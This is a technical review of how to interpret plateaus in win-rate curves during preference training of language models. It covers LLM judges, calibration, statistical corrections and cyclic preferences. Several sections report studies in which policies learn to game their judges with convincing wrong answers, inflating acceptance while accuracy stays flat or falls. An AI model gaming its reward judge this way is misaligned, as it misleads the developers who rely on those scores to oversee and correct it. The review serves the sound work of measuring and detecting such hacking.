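Most of the fooled judges had accepted ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Of 220 such answers that Wang classified, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. In nearly all cells, the answers that fooled the judge were shorter than the wrong answers it rejected, so padding doesn't explain the result.

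Wang repeated the training with correct labels as the reward to test whether the judges' rewards had caused the poor results. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve in the main experiment was due to the judges' rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it may have had little to learn from this recipe under any reward. That would not explain its collapses, though, because with correct labels it finished at 32%, close to where it started.

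These accuracies are for the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. After 50 steps against the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of the larger policy's randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points, while that of its most likely answers rose by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured, and training on correct labels had the same early effect. This is a real gain for a user who samples answers, and it could explain part of an early climb in win rate.

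### How the judge can set the height of the plateau

Across the 12 cells, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the plateau in the fooled fraction was −0.69, so judges that discriminated better at the start tended to be fooled less. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14 and is probably too narrow, because the cells share judges and policies. Wang couldn't rule out that the gap in ability between judge and policy explains the pattern just as well as the judge's AUC does.

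AUC is only a limited guide to the plateau. The Qwen 3B, Llama 8B and OLMo 7B judges had almost the same AUC with the smaller policy, yet their plateaus ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. A judge's average accuracy on early answers doesn't show how many convincing wrong answers the policy will later learn to produce.

A short calculation connects these mistakes to the height of the curve. If a is the policy's accuracy, T the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

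acceptance rate = a × T + (1 − a) × F.

When accuracy stays the same and the judge already accepts nearly all correct answers, the acceptance rate can rise only if F rises. The acceptance rate levels off when the policy stops finding new ways to get wrong answers accepted. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same equation to show that the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a. A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore have an acceptance rate up to 80 points above its accuracy, compared with up to 10 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time.

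Zhou's experiment came close to that limit. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and trained on the results with DPO. Zhou suppressed its step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a longer, five-round version, acceptance held near 90% and accuracy remained roughly flat. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, acceptance didn't inflate and accuracy rose by three points.

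The height of this plateau depended as much on the judging procedure as on the judge's ability. After training, the Qwen judge still accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers when prompted to recompute the solution. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Under that procedure, the same policy's overall acceptance rate would have been about 20%.

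*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for such blind spots. A judge reduces many qualities to one score, so very different responses can score the same. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get equal scores, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, training on those scores does not favour the valid one.

An acceptance rate is easy to convert to a win rate. Suppose an oracle can only accept or reject each answer, prefers an accepted answer to a rejected one, and treats all other pairs as ties. Counting ties as half, a policy's win rate against its starting point is then ½ + (p − p₀)/2, where p₀ and p are the acceptance rates before and after training. In Wang's cell with the smaller policy and the Qwen 3B judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91%, which gives a win rate of 67%, a clear improvement. But accuracy fell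 from 33% to 25%, so the win rate scored by correct answers would have been 46%, which means the policy had become worse.

### Small models, short runs and a judge that was also the trainer

Those who trust the curve can reply that Wang's set-up made judge hacking unusually easy. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the runs were short, training used no KL penalty, and the judges answered without reasoning. Wang also added the comparison with held-out accuracy after most of the runs, so it was not the study's original test.

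Policy size is probably not the main issue. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The training judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models applied the same list for evaluation only. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, its score rose sharply while the panel's plateaued. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the seven-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

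A better judge made a large difference, which partly supports the defenders. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the two scores moved closely together and HealthBench scores were still improving at the end. The panel still rejected 15–21% of newly satisfied medical criteria, but that share did not grow.

A policy can also improve under a flawed judge before it learns to exploit it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy's accuracy rose to about 73%, above the judge's 67%, then fell while its reward kept rising. Wang's policies never had this early improvement, so Wang's results may understate the value of a judge's reward.

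Not every policy learns to fool its judge. When Zhou repeated the self-training experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs without a significant change in accuracy, but the other two runs showed no inflation. When the Qwen model was allowed to reason step by step, its initial accuracy rose to 84%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only nine points. The risk is greatest when the policy still gets many answers wrong and the judge can't detect the errors.

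The objection that is harder to answer concerns the judge's role. In both Wang's and Zhou's main experiments, the judge whose acceptance rate rose also supplied the reward, so training directly rewarded the policy for exploiting that judge's mistakes. A held-out judge supplies no reward, so a plateau under that judge would mislead in the same way only if it shared blind spots with the training judge or had others that the policy's outputs happened to trigger.

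## The view that the judge must be recalibrated before its plateau means anything

A judge with blind spots can still be useful to a developer who knows how large its errors are. On this view, a judge's score is a surrogate, an easier measurement that stands in for one that is harder to get. Doctors use blood pressure this way because waiting to see who has a stroke takes years. A surrogate works only while its relation to the real outcome holds, and a new treatment can change that relation. Each checkpoint in preference training is in effect a new treatment, so developers need to compare the judge with trusted labels again, on the new outputs, before they conclude anything from a flat win-rate curve.

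### A bias that can move

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, split a policy's true value into two parts. Write V_t for the true value of checkpoint t, such as the share of prompts on which careful human raters prefer its answer. A calibration function f converts each judge score S into the quality that trusted raters would, on average, give a response with that score. Then

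V_t = A_t + b_t,

where A_t is the average of f(S) over the checkpoint's responses, and b_t, the residual bias, is the average of true quality minus f(S). The equation holds for any judge and any f, because b_t collects whatever the calibrated score misses. Between two checkpoints,

V₂ − V₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (b₂ − b₁).

When the judge's score is flat, any change in true value must have been offset by an equal change in the judge's bias. A plateau therefore shows that true value is flat only if the bias is constant. The bias doesn't have to be zero. If the judge overrates every checkpoint by five points, the curve is five points too high but still levels off when true value does.

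A win rate makes this concrete. Let q be the true win rate, Se (sensitivity) the share of true wins that the judge recognises, and Sp (specificity) the share of true losses that it recognises. The observed win rate p then follows the same equation as the acceptance rate in the previous section:

p = q × Se + (1 − q) × (1 − Sp).

Here is an invented case with two checkpoints:

| | Earlier | Later |
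|---|---|---|
| True win rate (q) | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (Se) | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity (Sp) | 80% | 66% |
| True wins counted as wins | 54% | 45% |
| True losses counted as wins | 8% | 17% |
| Observed win rate (p) | 62% | 62% |
| Bias (q − p) | −2 points | −12 points |

The policy has gone from a clear lead to a tie, but the curve hasn't moved. Training can lower specificity by much more than this. In Wang's experiment, the specificity of the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge fell from 73% to 14%.

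If both error rates stay constant, the observed win rate changes by Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1) times the change in the true win rate. J is 0.7 at the earlier checkpoint, so a ten-point drop in the true win rate would lower the observed one by seven points. When the error rates are constant and J is positive, a flat curve means a flat true win rate, apart from sampling error. A developer can check whether the error rates are constant.

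### Calibrate once, then test each policy

Causal Judge Evaluation is a procedure for making that check. It has four steps:

1. The developer scores all responses with a cheap judge and collects trusted labels for a small random sample from a base policy.
2. On that sample, the developer fits f by isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing step function closest to the labels. A second version also takes response length into account, because judges often favour long answers of the same quality.
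3. Each new policy answers the same prompts. The judge scores the answers, f converts the scores, and their average estimates the policy's value.
4. For each new policy, the developer collects another 50 to 200 trusted labels and tests whether the average residual, label minus f(S), is zero. If it is, the old calibration can stay in use. If not, the developer recalibrates or declines to state a value for that policy.

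Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an "unhelpful" policy instructed to confuse and mislead users. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted labels. The results therefore show how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, not how well it can stand in for people.

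Calibration mattered more for the values than for the ranking. Raw judge scores put 91% of policy pairs in the right order, and calibrated scores that took length into account managed 94%. But the 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Calibrated intervals did so about 95% of the time, provided they included the uncertainty in f itself. (These interval results exclude the unhelpful policy.)

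The residual test showed no significant bias for the new seed, the new prompt or the larger model. This gives some support to people who trust the curve, since ordinary changes to a policy didn't break the calibration. The unhelpful policy failed the test. The calibrated judge overrated its answers by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this wasn't enough to change the policy's rank.

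### When the calibration didn't carry over

Two more failures came from a coding experiment, in which unit tests supplied the true labels. GPT-4o-mini judged solutions to 257 Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, and Landesberg and Narayan calibrated it on solutions by GPT-4o. Two other versions of GPT-4o with different prompts passed the residual test. GPT-4o-mini's own solutions and a policy that wrote deliberately buggy code did not. Subtracting each residual from the true pass rate gives the value that the calibrated judge would have reported:

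| Policy | True pass rate | Average residual | Calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used for calibration) | 87.4% | 0 | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −6.5 points | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −28.0 points | 84.0% |

If these had been three checkpoints of one run, the calibrated curve would have been flat and then dropped by three points, while the true pass rate fell by 31.

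Landesberg and Narayan attribute the GPT-4o-mini failure to the model judging its own work. They point out that 31% of the buggy policy's solutions had scores in a low range where the calibration sample contained few examples. A simpler cause may have contributed to both failures. They report a Youden's J of only 0.05 on code correctness, which means the judge could barely tell working code from broken code. When a judge gives good and bad responses nearly the same scores, calibration maps nearly everything to the average of the sample it was fitted on, so the resulting curve is flat however the policy changes.

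Isotonic regression can also create a plateau at the top of the scale. It has no labels beyond the highest score in the calibration sample, so it gives every higher score the same value. Preference training pushes scores upwards, so a calibrated curve may level off only because the policy's scores have risen above the calibrated range. Landesberg and Narayan recommend withholding estimates of a policy's value when more than 5% of its scores fall outside that range and the calibration function is flat at its ends.

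None of their policies had been trained against the judge, so the three passes are weaker evidence about checkpoints. A new system prompt changes a policy's answers without regard to the judge's mistakes, but training can push the policy toward answers that exploit them.

A pass is also informative only if there are enough labels. In the invented example, the bias shifts by ten points. A standard test at the 5% level would detect that shift about one time in five with 50 labels per checkpoint and about two times in three with 200. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 270. Even with enough labels, a test of the average can miss errors that cancel out, such as when the judge overrates bad answers and underrates good ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately within each tenth of the score range to catch these errors.

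### Correcting a win rate

Once a developer has fresh labels, they can correct the curve as well as test it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which rearranges the equation for the observed win rate:

q = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Correcting the later checkpoint's win rate with its own error rates gives (0.62 + 0.66 − 1) / 0.56 = 50%, which is right. Using the earlier checkpoint's error rates for both checkpoints gives 60% for each, so the plateau drops by two points but stays flat.

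Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't estimate the error rates. It takes the judge's win rate and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample, which is a direct estimate of b_t. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human ones poorly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the untuned version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. Their formulas give these margins for the later checkpoint in the example, with 200 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts:

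| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50% ± 6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% ± 9.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% ± 6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 50% ± 5.7 |

These intervals are wide for a curve on which developers may want to interpret changes of one or two points, and intervals from real data can be wider. When Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, their intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time but spanned 18 to 27 points.

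Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when labels are old because it stays unbiased if the share of wins changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this by calibrating on samples with 30% or 70% wins and testing on data with 51%. Their own method was off by 14 points in each case, and Rogan–Gladen by less than one on average. This matters for reusing a calibration because training is supposed to change the share of wins. But a policy that exploits the judge changes the error rates too, and then the Rogan–Gladen correction can make the estimate worse.

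*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. It came out 12.7 points behind on the raw verdicts, and 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49) after a Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any mismatch between the models.

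Separate calibration helped only partly. The Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the gap at 15 points, with an interval that excluded the true value.

Fiedler's results on mathematics are closer to a plateau, because the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points. The judge's J didn't differ significantly between them, so sharing a calibration looked defensible. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A developer who reused a calibration across two equally good checkpoints could therefore measure a decline when there was none.

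A flat judge score can also conceal an improvement. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated an app for practising job interviews in which the model that writes feedback received new instructions to write plainly. The feedback's true quality rose by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's average score changed by only −0.08 because the feedback became shorter and the judge favoured length. Fifteen labelled examples for each version of the instructions were enough to correct the estimated change to +1.43, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

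The judge in that simulation had passed an ordinary validation check, with an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Arawjo also found that, in simulations with rating scales, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was high, between 0.80 and 0.90. This is likely because a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. Arawjo's corrections assume that the developer chooses the labelled examples at random and hasn't used them to tune the judge.

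### Agreement overall and choices within a prompt

Correcting a judge's average doesn't make it better at choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and four responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with stored reference labels, which many teams would find acceptable. Yet choosing the highest-scoring response captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. It found the best response 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

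Most of the overall agreement between the judge and the reference labels came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and both the scores and the labels reflected this. These differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Within a prompt, the correlation between scores and labels was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it tied 67% of the pairs.

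An oracle win rate is based only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so the overall correlation is the wrong evidence for trusting it. When the judge in this study didn't tie a pair, it chose the better response 68% of the time. Suppose a developer computed a win rate from such scores, counting each tie as half a win. A policy that was truly better than its opponent on 70% of prompts would have an observed win rate of 52.4%. If the policy improved to 80%, the observed rate would rise by only 1.2 points, which would look like a plateau on a noisy curve.

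The problem is smaller for developers who ask the judge to compare two responses directly. In 7,000 such comparisons, GPT-5's tie rate fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement that it captured rose from 21% to 61%, though the sample included 500 easy pairs that raised the latter share. But direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget. The choice of judge also matters. On 500 prompts, scoring with GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 19% for Llama 3.3 70B.

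Across five judges, isotonic calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of these choices practically unchanged. It applies a never-decreasing function, which can't reverse the order of two scores, so if a judge scored the worse response higher before calibration, it can't score the better one higher afterwards.

A judge's validation score also depends on the candidate responses used to test it. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar ones. Successive checkpoints late in training tend to produce similar responses, so a validation set with obvious winners will overstate the judge's usefulness at that stage. Landesberg expects that a judge that struggles to rank responses to the same prompt will also slow preference training, but ran no training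 to test this. If that is right, some policies may level off because the judge can't distinguish their current answers from slightly better ones.

### The price and quality of trusted labels

One obvious objection is that human labels cost money, and a developer who needs new ones at every checkpoint could estimate the win rate from them without the judge. Lee and colleagues found some support for this objection. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none produced a corrected estimate with lower variance than the estimate from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, where the judge's task is easier, GPT-4.1-mini did produce one.

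Landesberg and Narayan report much larger savings. For 5,000 prompts and five policies, labelling every response with GPT-5 would have cost $55, compared with $4.05 for judging every response and labelling 5% of one policy's. But the $4.05 excludes the residual tests and is based on using one calibration for all five policies. Calibrating each policy separately would reduce the saving from about 14-fold to 9-fold, and a developer whose policy keeps changing may have to do this.

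The tuned form of prediction-powered inference is a better reply, because in large samples it never does worse than the human labels alone. With plenty of judge verdicts, it makes each human label worth about 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which increases the effective number of labels by roughly half, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. In the invented example, ρ² falls from 0.50 to 0.33 as specificity drops, so each human label is worth two at the earlier checkpoint but only one and a half at the later one, where the developer has more reason to check the judge.

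Developers can also reduce the number of labels by labelling only the two checkpoints where the raw curve shows an apparent plateau beginning and ending. In the example, this would take about 540 labels, however many checkpoints lie between them. It would miss a rise and fall within the plateau, but it would detect most ten-point losses between the two checkpoints.

A second objection is that human labels are also noisy. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that raters agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Random mistakes mainly increase the number of labels needed. If raters choose the better answer 80% of the time regardless of which model wrote it, a fall in the true win rate from 60% to 50% appears in their labels as a fall from 56% to 50%. The loss is still visible, but detecting it takes nearly three times as many labels.

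Mistakes that grow with training are more serious. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that persuade both people and the judge, the bias in the human labels will also shift during training, and calibrating the judge against those labels won't reveal it. Developers can reduce this risk by giving raters more time, choosing raters with more expertise, or including tasks with answers they can check, such as code with unit tests. Checkable tasks only partly solve the problem, because a judge's error rates on code may differ greatly from those on open-ended writing.

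## Has the policy stopped changing, or only its score?

A win rate summarizes a policy's answers to hundreds of prompts in one number, so very different policies can have the same win rate. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a flat curve doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing. The policy may be improving too slowly for the test to detect, or it may already win nearly every comparison, so the win rate has little room to rise. It may also be cycling between styles, or getting better at some things and worse at others.

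Developers can measure how much the policy is changing by sampling responses to a set of prompts and estimating the KL divergence between successive checkpoints. If the divergence is close to zero, the policy has hardly changed on those prompts. If it is large, the policy is still changing, and the developer has to find out why the win rate has plateaued.

### Improvements too small for the test set

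A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points. If a developer tests two checkpoints on separate sets of 805 prompts, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.5 points. A true improvement of two points would then reach significance at the 5% level only about one time in eight. Detecting it 80% of the time takes

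n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.02² = 9,800

prompts for each checkpoint. Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of one verdict when the win rate is 50%.

Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts, against the same saved answers from the opponent, makes the comparison much more precise. On some prompts the opponent's answer is so poor that both checkpoints win, and on others it is so good that both lose. These prompts add noise to each win rate, but they drop out of the difference. Only prompts on which the verdict changes count, so the number needed is roughly proportional to how many of them there are:

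| Share of prompts on which the verdict changes | Prompts needed to detect a two-point gain |
|---|---|
| 50% (as if the verdicts were unrelated) | 9,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 |

Reusing prompts doesn't make the height of the curve more certain, because an unusually easy or hard set of prompts affects every checkpoint. Verdicts can also change when the policy hasn't, since a policy that samples its answers will write different ones each time. Drawing several answers per prompt reduces this noise. Zhou and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 100 prompts, which puts the standard error of a 75% win rate between 1.4 and 4.3 points, depending on how often the ten verdicts on a prompt agree. From the third epoch on, their EGPO curve stayed between 74.4% and 77.4%, so much of its movement could be noise.

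Small tests can even reverse a ranking. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation on 36 examples whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 examples and 2.2 with 500.

Failing to detect a change also doesn't show that there isn't one. To establish a plateau with a tolerance of two points, a developer needs an interval for the change that lies entirely within ±2 points. If the true change is zero and the checkpoints use separate prompts, an 80% chance of getting such an interval requires about 10,700 prompts per checkpoint. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about public leaderboards. It calls a benchmark stagnant when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and warns that the cause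 may be noise, an insensitive test or a limit on the models.

### A plateau test that needs hindsight

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, give an explicit test for when a curve has levelled off. They trained language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems every five steps. To reduce noise, they fitted a smooth curve (a fifth-degree polynomial) to the results. A plateau starts at the earliest point where two conditions hold and keep holding for at least 6% of the run:

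- **The curve is locally flat.** Over the next tenth of the run, it changes by no more than 2% of its total range, or half a percentage point if that is larger.
- **Little gain remains.** The best value the curve reaches later is higher by no more than 10% of the total range, again with a minimum tolerance of half a point.

If accuracy rises from 50% to 70% over a run, the plateau starts once accuracy changes by at most half a percentage point over the next tenth of the run and is within two percentage points of the best it reaches later.

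The first condition can be checked after a short wait, but the second can be checked only when the run is complete. The win rate of Zhou and colleagues' MPO policy stayed between 57% and 59% for six epochs, then jumped. With results from all ten epochs, the second condition would rule out a plateau in those early epochs. A developer checking at epoch 6 would have no later results, so the remaining gain would appear to be close to zero. Jia and colleagues describe their test as retrospective and use it to compare completed runs.

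They also show how much a plateau can depend on the training method, even when the score comes from checkable answers rather than a judge. In one comparison, they varied the ratio of reward to KL penalty. Runs with a larger ratio, which pushes the policy harder towards high-reward answers, levelled off markedly earlier. The run with the smallest ratio levelled off last but ended with lower accuracy, so a later plateau isn't necessarily better.

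Changing how the reward is shared had a clearer benefit. In the standard set-up, the policy writes eight answers to a problem and each correct one earns a full point. In the alternative, the correct answers split a single point, so the policy gains less from problems it can already solve. With GRPO and the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5%. Each configuration had only one training run, but accuracy improved with all six training methods on both models. Since the same model could do better, the lower plateau had reflected a limit of the training method.

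Entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are, is another common sign of whether training has settled. Jia and colleagues rewarded higher entropy in two ways for the first 500 steps of a run, then returned to ordinary training for another 500. Entropy rose under both, but neither run ended with higher accuracy than the run without the bonus. Sharing out the reward generally lowered entropy while accuracy rose. A developer therefore can't infer a change in accuracy from a change in entropy, or the reverse.

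### When the policy already wins almost every comparison

Suppose the oracle's scores for each model are normally distributed with a variance of one, and the policy's average is m points above the opponent's. The difference between two scores then has a mean of m and a variance of two, so the policy's win rate is Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with the Bradley–Terry curve, equal steps in m bring smaller and smaller gains:

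| Lead in average score (m) | Win rate | Expected losses on 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 403 |
| 1 | 76% | 193 |
| 2 | 92% | 63 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 14 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2 |

Sampling error also shrinks as the win rate nears 100%, but not enough to offset the smaller change in win rate. If each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of prompts, detecting an improvement of 0.1 in m takes about 4,900 prompts per checkpoint when the policy is level with its opponent (m = 0), and about 32,000 when m = 3.

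Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a real example. They trained 13 versions of a model that summarises text and had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare every version with every other and with the starting model. All 13 beat the starting model between 94% and 99% of the time, which makes them look much alike. Three of them show how much that comparison left out:

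| Model | Against the starting model | Against the standard RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to beat the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Standard RLHF | 99.0% | 50% |
| Trained against a blend of itself and the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |

If these models had been checkpoints of one run, the win rate against the starting model would have dipped slightly at the last checkpoint, even though it beat the previous one in direct comparison. The model trained only to beat the starting model did worst against it, possibly because it soon won most of its training comparisons and had little left to learn from. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods individually, so there may be other causes.

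The usual remedy is a stronger opponent. Win rate is most sensitive to changes in skill near 50%, so improvements are easiest to see against an opponent about as good as the policy. If the opponent is too strong, the policy loses almost every time, and improvements are again hard to see. Win rates from before and after a mid-run change of opponent aren't directly comparable, but a developer can relate them by testing several checkpoints against both opponents.

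Raw scores from a reward model aren't capped at 100%, so they can show that a policy is still improving after its win rate has flattened, but a few extreme scores can raise their average a lot. Marks out of ten from a prompted judge are capped. Developers can also reverse the formula to estimate the lead from the win rate, but when the win rate is near 100%, the estimate depends on very few verdicts. With 805 prompts and two losses, the estimated lead is 4.0, and one loss more or fewer would move it by 0.2 to 0.3.

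Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models are indistinguishable and score close to the maximum possible. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed signs of saturation. In practice they use the highest score so far as the ceiling. That wouldn't work for a training curve, because a flat curve is always close to its own maximum, so a developer needs to know the actual ceiling. With a strong KL penalty, it may be 62%, as in the earlier two-answer example, and more training won't improve a policy at that level unless the penalty changes.

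### Preferences that go in circles

Most of the calculations so far assume that every response has a single score, which isn't possible when preferences are circular.

Suppose a policy can answer in three styles: brief (A), detailed (B) and conversational (C). A third of raters always prefer A to B, another third always prefer B to C, and the rest always prefer C to A. Each rater chooses at random in the other two comparisons. No one has circular preferences, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Munos and colleagues use the same construction to show that a group's preferences can form a cycle.

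Now suppose the policy moves from B to A, then to C and back to B, always adopting the style that beats its current one. Its progress looks completely different depending on the opponent:

| Policy's style | Against the previous checkpoint | Against an even mixture of the styles | Against a model that always uses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 50% | 33% |
| A | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 67% | 50% | 67% |
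| B | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The first comparison suggests steady progress, the second a plateau, and the third a rise followed by a collapse. Every style has a win rate of exactly 50% against the even mixture, because it beats one style, loses to another and ties with itself. The win rate against that mixture would therefore stay flat no matter how the policy changed.

The policy's distance from the reference policy, which developers often track, can also stay flat while the policy changes. Suppose the reference policy uses three styles equally, and the trained policy uses one style 60% of the time and the others 20% each, but keeps changing its favourite. Its KL divergence from the reference policy stays at 0.15 nats, even though the divergence between one stage and the next is 0.44 nats.

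### Guarantees for the average policy and for the last one

Several training methods address circular preferences by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-style example, the equilibrium is the even mixture. The methods differ in what they guarantee about the policy at the end of training.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a classic update in which the policy repeatedly plays against itself:

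π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y beats π_t)).

A response becomes more likely if it tends to beat the current policy, and the step size η controls how quickly. If the updates are exact and η is chosen suitably, the average of all T policies provably approaches an equilibrium. The duality gap measures how close the average policy is to that equilibrium. It equals twice the best win rate any opponent can achieve against the average policy, minus one, so a gap of 0.1 means that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time. The bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

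The theorem doesn't cover the last policy, and in the three-style example the last policy never gets closer to equilibrium. Let D_t be the KL divergence of the even mixture from π_t. Substituting the update gives

D_{t+1} − D_t = log E[exp(η × P(y beats π_t))] − η/2,

where the average is over responses y from π_t. The η/2 appears because the even mixture wins half its comparisons against any policy. A policy also wins half its comparisons against itself, so by Jensen's inequality the first term is at least η/2. The distance from the equilibrium therefore never falls, and it grows whenever some of the policy's styles do better against it than others. The policy circles the equilibrium and slowly drifts outwards, while the average over many rounds stays close to the centre.

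Developers normally deploy a single checkpoint, whereas using the average policy would mean storing every past model and choosing one at random for each response. The last checkpoint's win rate could be flat whether the policy has reached equilibrium or is still circling it, and a guarantee about the average policy doesn't show which is true.

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the last policy converges. Each round, the method blends the current policy with the reference policy, then takes a step to improve on the blend. The blending pulls the policy inwards, which stops it from circling indefinitely. After T rounds with a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the last policy is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. Nash-MD converges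 to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which can differ from the equilibrium of the raters' preferences alone.

Zhou and colleagues compare the guarantees of eight such methods. Those for Nash-MD, INPO, MPO and their own EGPO cover the last policy. Those for the other four, including the method by Wu and colleagues, cover only the average. Only EGPO has a bound on how long the last policy takes to approach an equilibrium without a KL penalty. Its proof, like that for Nash-MD, assumes a separate parameter for every response. A neural network shares parameters across responses, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a flat curve in a real run.

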